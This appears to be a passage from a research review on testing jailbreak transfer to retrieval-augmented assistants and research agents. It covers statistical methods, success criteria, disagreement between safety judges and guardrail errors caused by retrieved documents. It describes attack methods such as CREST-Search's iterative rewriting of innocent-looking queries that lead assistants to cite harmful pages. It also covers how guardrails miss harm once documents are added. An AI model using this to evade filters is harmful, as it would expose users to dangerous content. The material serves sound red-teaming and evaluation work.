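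The main experiments include no chat jailbreak for comparison, so these results don't show that chat jailbreaks miss the risks of research agents. They also don't show how the plain models respond to the reworded requests. Intent Hijack resembles older attacks that disguise a request as a harmless task, and it might work on the plain models too. If it did, it would be a chat jailbreak that transfers well to agents, which would suggest that chat jailbreaks can reveal some of those risks.

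Chen and colleagues have a better case that a scoring method made for chat can miss harm in long reports. StrongREJECT's own scorer gave the plain QwQ-32B 0.00 and the agent 0.08, while DeepREJECT gave them 0.01 and 2.31. Human experts who applied the DeepREJECT criteria gave the agent's reports 2.12, which supports the automatic scores but not necessarily the criteria. On a second benchmark, the two scorers differed much less. With QwQ-32B as the judge, the agent scored 2.04 on DeepREJECT and 1.71 on StrongREJECT. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, it scored 1.62 on DeepREJECT and slightly higher, 1.70, on StrongREJECT. So the choice of scorer can change the results a great deal, but apparently not on every set of requests.

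### Testing commercial search assistants

In *When Search Goes Wrong*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the only direct comparison in this report between methods made for chat, including GCG, and a method made for search, their own CREST-Search. They tested four commercial assistants with built-in web search, two from OpenAI and two from Google. CREST-Search writes innocent-looking questions meant to lead the assistant to harmful web pages. It sends each question to the live system, checks the pages that the answer cites, and rewrites the question if the pages are harmless, for up to ten rounds. The researchers then trained a model on the successful questions to write new ones more efficiently.

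| Method | Queries that exposed a risk |
|---|---|
| GCG | 5.2% |
| RED-EVAL, a multi-turn conversation | 5.7% |
| DangerousQA, a set of dangerous questions | 10.5% |
| HarmBench, automated test cases | 11.6% |
| CREST-Search | 80.5% |

Ou and colleagues conclude that the existing methods can't transfer directly to models with search. But CREST-Search's lead over them is smaller than it looks, because a query counts as successfully exposing a risk if either the answer or a page it cites is harmful. In 74.7% of CREST-Search's successes, only the cited page was harmful. About 20% of its queries produced a harmful answer, which is still roughly twice the success rate of the best chat method, even with that method's harmful citations included. Counting CREST-Search's harmful citations as well raises the lead to about seven to one.

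Whether a harmful citation should count depends on the question. An assistant fails its user if it cites a hate group's website as an authority, but it may do nothing wrong by citing a news report on a violent crime, even though an automatic filter could flag that page. Ou and colleagues used two such filters and counted a page as harmful if either flagged it, which will have increased false alarms.

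The 5.2% result for GCG is the closest thing to a test of adversarial suffixes on a model that runs its own searches, but it is weak evidence of how searching affected them. Ou and colleagues didn't run the same prompts on the assistants with search turned off, and GCG's 2023 suffixes already did badly on newer commercial models without search. In the comparison, CREST-Search also received feedback from live search results while its questions were being developed, and the chat methods targeted unsafe answers, not unsafe citations.

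That feedback seems to have helped a good deal. CREST-Search exposed risks with 34.6% of its questions about harassment after one round of rewriting and 73.8% after ten. A chat method such as PAIR, which also revises its prompts, could use the same feedback if it were given the cited pages as well as the reply. Ou and colleagues didn't test this, so we can't tell from their comparison how much of the gap comes from the other methods being designed for chat and how much from their not receiving the search results.

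## How should transfer be measured?

To measure transfer, a tester should send the same harmful requests to the same model with and without the attack, in five contexts that range from the plain prompt to the live retrieval system. None of the studies described so far did all of this. An and colleagues came closest, but they left out the requests that the model answers once documents are added, even without the attack, and they changed the template and added the documents at the same time.

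### Five contexts, with and without the attack

The tester uses the same five contexts that help separate the causes of a suffix's failure, but now also sends each request without its suffix.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 harmful requests and, for each one, a suffix found on the plain model. The tester sends every request in every context, once with its suffix and once without, and counts the unsafe answers. The numbers in this table are invented.

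| Context | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe with attack | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2% | 62% | 60 points |
| RAG template, no documents | 1% | 48% | 47 points |
| Random documents | 1% | 40% | 39 points |
| Documents frozen from the original query | 9% | 44% | 35 points |
| Live retrieval | 9% | 26% | 17 points |

Each context differs from the one above it in one respect, so subtracting neighbouring rows isolates the effect of each change. For the attacked requests:

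Template: 48 − 62 = −14

Extra text: 40 − 48 = −8

Relevant documents instead of random ones: 44 − 40 = +4

Retrieval drift: 26 − 44 = −18

The suffixes lose 36 points in total, and half of that loss comes from drift. A tester who compared only the top and bottom rows would see the total loss but couldn't tell whether the template, the documents or the retriever caused it.

The test needs the column without an attack because the +4 alone could be mistaken for evidence that relevant documents help the suffix. Those documents also raise the rate of unsafe answers to bare requests by 8 points, so the suffix adds 35 points with relevant documents, compared with 39 with random ones. This smaller gain doesn't prove that the suffix got weaker, because the suffix can't add an unsafe answer where the model already gives one. Assuming that the suffix never spoils an unsafe answer the bare request would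 get, it works on about 39% of the otherwise refused requests with random documents (39 of 99) and about 38% with relevant ones (35 of 91). The relevant documents therefore make the model more willing to answer but leave the suffix almost as strong.

The same table covers two of the three meanings of transfer. The attacked column measures prompt transfer, with a fall from 62% to 26%. The column without an attack measures verdict transfer, and there a model that looked safe, with 2% unsafe answers, gives unsafe answers 9% of the time. Measuring method transfer requires one more column, for suffixes found by a new search run with documents in place.

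Without an attack, live retrieval fetches the same documents that the tester froze, so those two cells should match. Both are worth running because any gap between them shows how much the results vary by chance. A useful extra cell gives the model the request without the suffix, but with the documents that the attacked query fetched. If the model refuses more often there than with the original documents, part of the drift effect comes from the new documents, regardless of how the suffix affects the model.

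As before, every RAG context should use the instruction that also lets the model use its own knowledge. The size of each effect depends on the order of the steps. For example, a new template might matter less once a prompt contains five long paragraphs, but the table can't show whether it does.

### How many requests are enough?

An attack success rate measured on a sample of requests has a margin of error. For a rate p measured on n independent requests, the usual 95% interval is

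p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50 requests and a success rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 31%. The margin falls to about 5.5 points with 200 requests and about 2.5 with 1,000. The margin is larger for the difference between two such rates. With two separate groups of 50 requests and success rates near 20%, the rates have to differ by about 16 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

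The formula is unreliable for rates near zero, which are common in the column without an attack. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 50 requests, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true rate could still be about 6%. Fifty requests therefore couldn't show that a plain model's rate is as low as the 0.3% that An and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B on 5,592 questions. Bare requests need no search, so a tester can run thousands of them and attack a random few hundred.

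Running the attack several times on each request helps less than it seems to. If An and colleagues' 250 attempts, five on each of 50 requests, were all independent, a 20% success rate would have a margin of about 5 points. But attempts on the same request tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction gives the number of independent attempts that would carry as much information:

effective attempts = n · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

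Here n is the number of requests, m is the number of attempts on each, and ρ is the correlation between two attempts on the same request. If ρ is 0.5, the 250 attempts are equivalent to about 83 independent attempts, and the margin is 8.6 points. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 50, and the repeats add no information.

A tester who doesn't know ρ can use the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. A program draws 50 requests at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all five results for each request it draws. It calculates the success rate, repeats the draw and calculation several thousand times, and uses the middle 95% of the rates as the confidence interval. Because each request's results stay together, the interval accounts for the correlation between them.

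The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a more elaborate approach in its report AI 800-3. NIST applied generalised linear mixed models, a kind of regression that can give each test question its own difficulty, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It found that these regressions often estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques and could separate the sources of variation in the scores. The benchmarks measured knowledge and reasoning, but the approach should suit jailbreak tests too, since jailbreak requests also differ in difficulty.

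Repeating each prompt is still useful because a deployed system usually samples its replies at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it on the third try. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran each prompt once with random sampling turned off, which makes a benchmark easy to reproduce but can't show this variation.

### Comparing each request with itself

The crossed test uses the same requests in every context, so the analysis should use a paired test, which compares each request's result in one context with its result in another. Differences in difficulty between requests then matter much less, because each request serves as its own control.

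Suppose the tester had attacked only 50 requests and got the same rates as in the table, 44% (22 successes) with frozen documents and 26% (13 successes) with live retrieval. If we treat the two results as coming from different requests, the drop is 18 points with a margin of error of 18.4 points, so we can't quite rule out chance. Now suppose the individual results look like this.

| | Succeeds with live retrieval | Fails with live retrieval |
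|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with frozen documents | 11 | 11 |
| Fails with frozen documents | 2 | 26 |

Of the 50 requests, 37 had the same result in both contexts, so only the other 13 help show which context is harder for the attack. Eleven of these succeeded only with frozen documents and two only with live retrieval. If the context made no difference, each of the 13 successes would be equally likely to occur in either context, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would occur about 2% of the time (McNemar's test). Analyzed as pairs, the same 50 requests give a margin of error of about 13 points on the 18-point drop, which is fairly good evidence that drift weakened the attack.

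Detecting a smaller effect takes more requests. A tester needs about 200 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point drop in success rate if the two contexts give different results for a quarter of the requests. If the tester tries each request several times in each context, they can calculate its success rate in both and analyse the differences, using one difference per request.

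A paired test needs the result for each request in both contexts, so other researchers can't run one from two published success rates. If the individual outcomes are also released, they can check whether a gap between the rates is real.

### What counts as a success?

A precise interval is of little use if two studies define a successful attack differently. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria used in seven well-known jailbreak studies. Some counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Others judged whether the reply answered the malicious prompt, whether it was harmful, or whether it broke Meta's or OpenAI's usage policy.

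Their own criterion is stricter. An attack succeeds only if the reply understands the harmful request and answers it completely, as an unaligned model would. Their method splits a reply into pieces, extracts the ones that bear on the original request, and revises the selection while that improves a score:

quality = relevance − β(1 − conciseness)

The constant β sets the penalty for keeping irrelevant text. A language model then judges only the extracted pieces, without the stories, code and other padding that jailbreaks often add to a reply. On 330 replies from GPT-4o mini that contained no stock refusal, the method agreed with human labels 97.27% of the time. The labels followed the method's definition of success, so this agreement shows that the method applies the definition well, but not that the definition is right.

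Requiring a complete answer could hide real harm in a retrieval system. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's benchmark, 42.2% of the documents that contained an answer gave only part of it. A model that repeated the dangerous half of a procedure would not meet Huang and colleagues' standard, but a developer would want to know about it. It seems better to record completeness and harm separately, and to set both definitions before seeing the results.

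### Refusing because of harm or for lack of information

Indira Saravanan and Fraser don't count a refusal for lack of information as safety, so they separated these refusals from those made because the request was harmful.

They started with 6,920 responses from five models and used a language model to sort the 4,065 that looked like refusals into refusals for safety, refusals for lack of information, and other. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common when the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, and more common still when the documents were random.

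One question was how a particular text describes causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, Phi-4-14B declined because the request was harmful and suggested where to seek support. With random documents, it replied that they were about gardening and didn't mention the subject. Both replies were safe, but the second gives no reason to expect a refusal when the retriever finds a document that answers the question.

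Two human annotators checked 100 of the labels and agreed with the labelling model on 84% to 85% of them, compared with 92% agreement between each other. In nearly all the disputed cases, the humans thought the reply wasn't a refusal. The model being tested would apologise for not having the right documents, then offer "general insights" and answer the question anyway. Tests that search for refusal phrases overstated the success of attacks on plain models, but on a retrieval system they could also understate it, because such an apology can come before a harmful answer.

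Results of the crossed test should therefore include the reason for each refusal as well as the rate of unsafe answers. For example, if live retrieval lowers attack success by 18 points, while refusals for safety rise by 3 points and refusals for lack of information rise by 15, most of the apparent protection comes from poor search results. The tester can check this by supplying a document that contains the answer to each request refused for lack of information. If the model then answers, it had refused because the retriever didn't find the information it needed.

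Some replies fit neither category. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found many in which the model pointed out that the request was harmful and then gave safe advice, such as how to defend a network against the requested attack. Some refusals gave both reasons. A test with only two labels, refused and complied, would mislabel all of these.

### How far do safety judges agree?

Whatever definition of harm a study uses, a language model usually has to apply it to thousands of answers. An and colleagues compared their safety judge, Llama Guard 2, with a judge built for HarmBench and found that the two agreed 85% of the time. They took this as a sign of good accuracy.

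The 85% is hard to interpret without knowing how often each judge labels an answer unsafe. If unsafe answers are rare, two judges will agree on most answers just by calling nearly everything safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If both judges label half the answers unsafe, they would agree by chance 50% of the time, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. If they each label 17% unsafe, they would agree by chance about 72% of the time, and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.47.

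The 17% is close to the average rate in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, so it isn't arbitrary. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.48 and 0.47 for the other two pairs.

The judges' overall rates were similar, but they disagreed a great deal about particular subjects.

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3: unsafe | ShieldGemma: unsafe | WildGuard: unsafe |
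|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma flagged almost no fraud, probably because its four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content. A tester who used only this judge could conclude that a system was safe on fraud with or without documents. The trends across the document conditions were much more consistent, and were broadly similar for all three judges once Indira Saravanan and Fraser averaged over many answers.

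A judge that makes the same mistakes in every context distorts a comparison less than it distorts a rate. Suppose a judge correctly flags 85% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the true share of unsafe answers fell from 44% to 26%, the measured share would fall from about 40% to 26%. The measured drop is smaller than the true one, but it is in the right direction.

### When the judge reads the documents too

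The judge's errors distort the comparison more if they change with the context. Suppose the same judge catches only 70% of unsafe answers when it also sees the retrieved documents. If the true rate of unsafe answers is 44% both with and without documents, the measured rate will be about 40% without them and 34% with them. An attack that transferred perfectly would appear to have a success rate 6 or 7 points lower with documents.

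She et al. measured how often retrieved documents change a guardrail's verdict by giving each guardrail the same answer twice, once with only the user's question and once with the documents as well. The flip rate, or share of verdicts that changed, averaged 8.4% and ranged from 5% to 15% between guardrails. The average is nearly as large as the 9.2% rate of unsafe answers that An et al. measured for Llama-3-8B with documents. She et al. checked 150 of the flips by hand and found that 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one, often because the guardrail missed harmful content that it had flagged without the documents.

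Adding one document caused most of the flips, and further documents added few. Contriever, a dense retriever, generally produced fewer flips than BM25 but still a substantial number. Random documents also caused flips, though for four of the five guardrails that screened answers, they caused 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points fewer than relevant ones. In the crossed test, such a judge would make somewhat different errors in the random and frozen contexts, so some of the difference between those rows would come from the judge.

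The flip rate also depended on which model wrote the answers. Answers from Gemma-7B produced the fewest flips with Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 but the most with GPT-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model that She and colleagues used as a guardrail. A judge that reads the documents can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as between contexts.

Adding harmless documents seemed to make guardrails that screened questions more likely to classify them as "safe". On 1,569 harmless questions chosen because they sound dangerous, many of the changed verdicts corrected false alarms, so only 33% of the changes were mistakes, compared with 72% on harmful questions. A developer who tested a guardrail only on harmless questions might therefore think that the documents had improved it.

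Simple remedies helped little. More reasoning lowered GPT-oss-120B's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five guardrails that screened questions, it raised the share of flips that were mistakes.

A tester has an easier solution than a developer because the tester can choose what the judge sees. An and colleagues gave their judge only the question and the answer. The tester should also remove the attack suffix from the question, because text designed to manipulate one language model might affect another. People should then label a random sample of answers from every cell without knowing which cell each came from. A large enough sample will show whether the judge misses more unsafe answers in one context than in another.

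If a deployed guardrail reads the documents in the real system, it should also read them in the test, because its mistakes affect users. The judge that scores the final output should remain separate from the guardrail.

### What official guidance says

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, recommends testing the whole application. A red-teaming guide that OWASP (2025) announced in January addresses both weaknesses in the model and problems in system integration. More recent guidance, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, describes retrieval as a second input channel that most test suites built around single prompts don't cover.

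To test that channel, it advises putting a test attack in a document and loading the document through the system's real ingestion process rather than pasting it into a prompt. The tester confirms that the retriever returns the document, then checks whether the model acts on the attack. If the attack fails, this shows whether the retriever missed the document or the model resisted the attack. The attack should also appear in documents that rank low for realistic queries, because a reranker may move them up. This advice is sound because frozen tests can overstate or understate the effect of planted attacks.

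The guidance also tells testers to send attacks to the system's interface, so that its filters are active, to use the deployed system's model version, prompts and settings, and to run each test several times. For agents, it recommends reporting how often an attack works instead of a single pass or fail, and checking that safety controls work under normal conditions before attacking them. This check corresponds to the cell with live retrieval and no attack.

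The guidance's section on retrieval mostly covers planted documents, forged sources and users who retrieve files they shouldn't see. It doesn't describe how to compare the same attack with and without documents. A tester who sends a GCG suffix through the system's interface, as the guidance recommends, learns how often it works there, which is what a developer most needs to know about that suffix. But if the suffix fails, the tester can't tell from this result whether the template, the documents or the drift stopped it, or whether a new search would succeed.

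Government guidance is less specific. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The announcement doesn't mention retrieval and says guidelines for other kinds of evaluation will follow. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, explicitly excludes red-team testing, even the automated kind that checks for refusals. In its starter kit for testing applications, IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists retrieval as a component to test under hallucination and inaccuracy.

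OWASP AI Exchange also advises repeating tests regularly, and at least before deployment. Repeating a test on a retrieval system can give a different result even if the model hasn't changed, because the corpus may have. An and colleagues mention news archives as an example of a corpus that keeps changing. A tester who saves a copy of the search index with each set of results can run the old requests on the old and new copies to find out whether a change in safety came from the documents or from something else.
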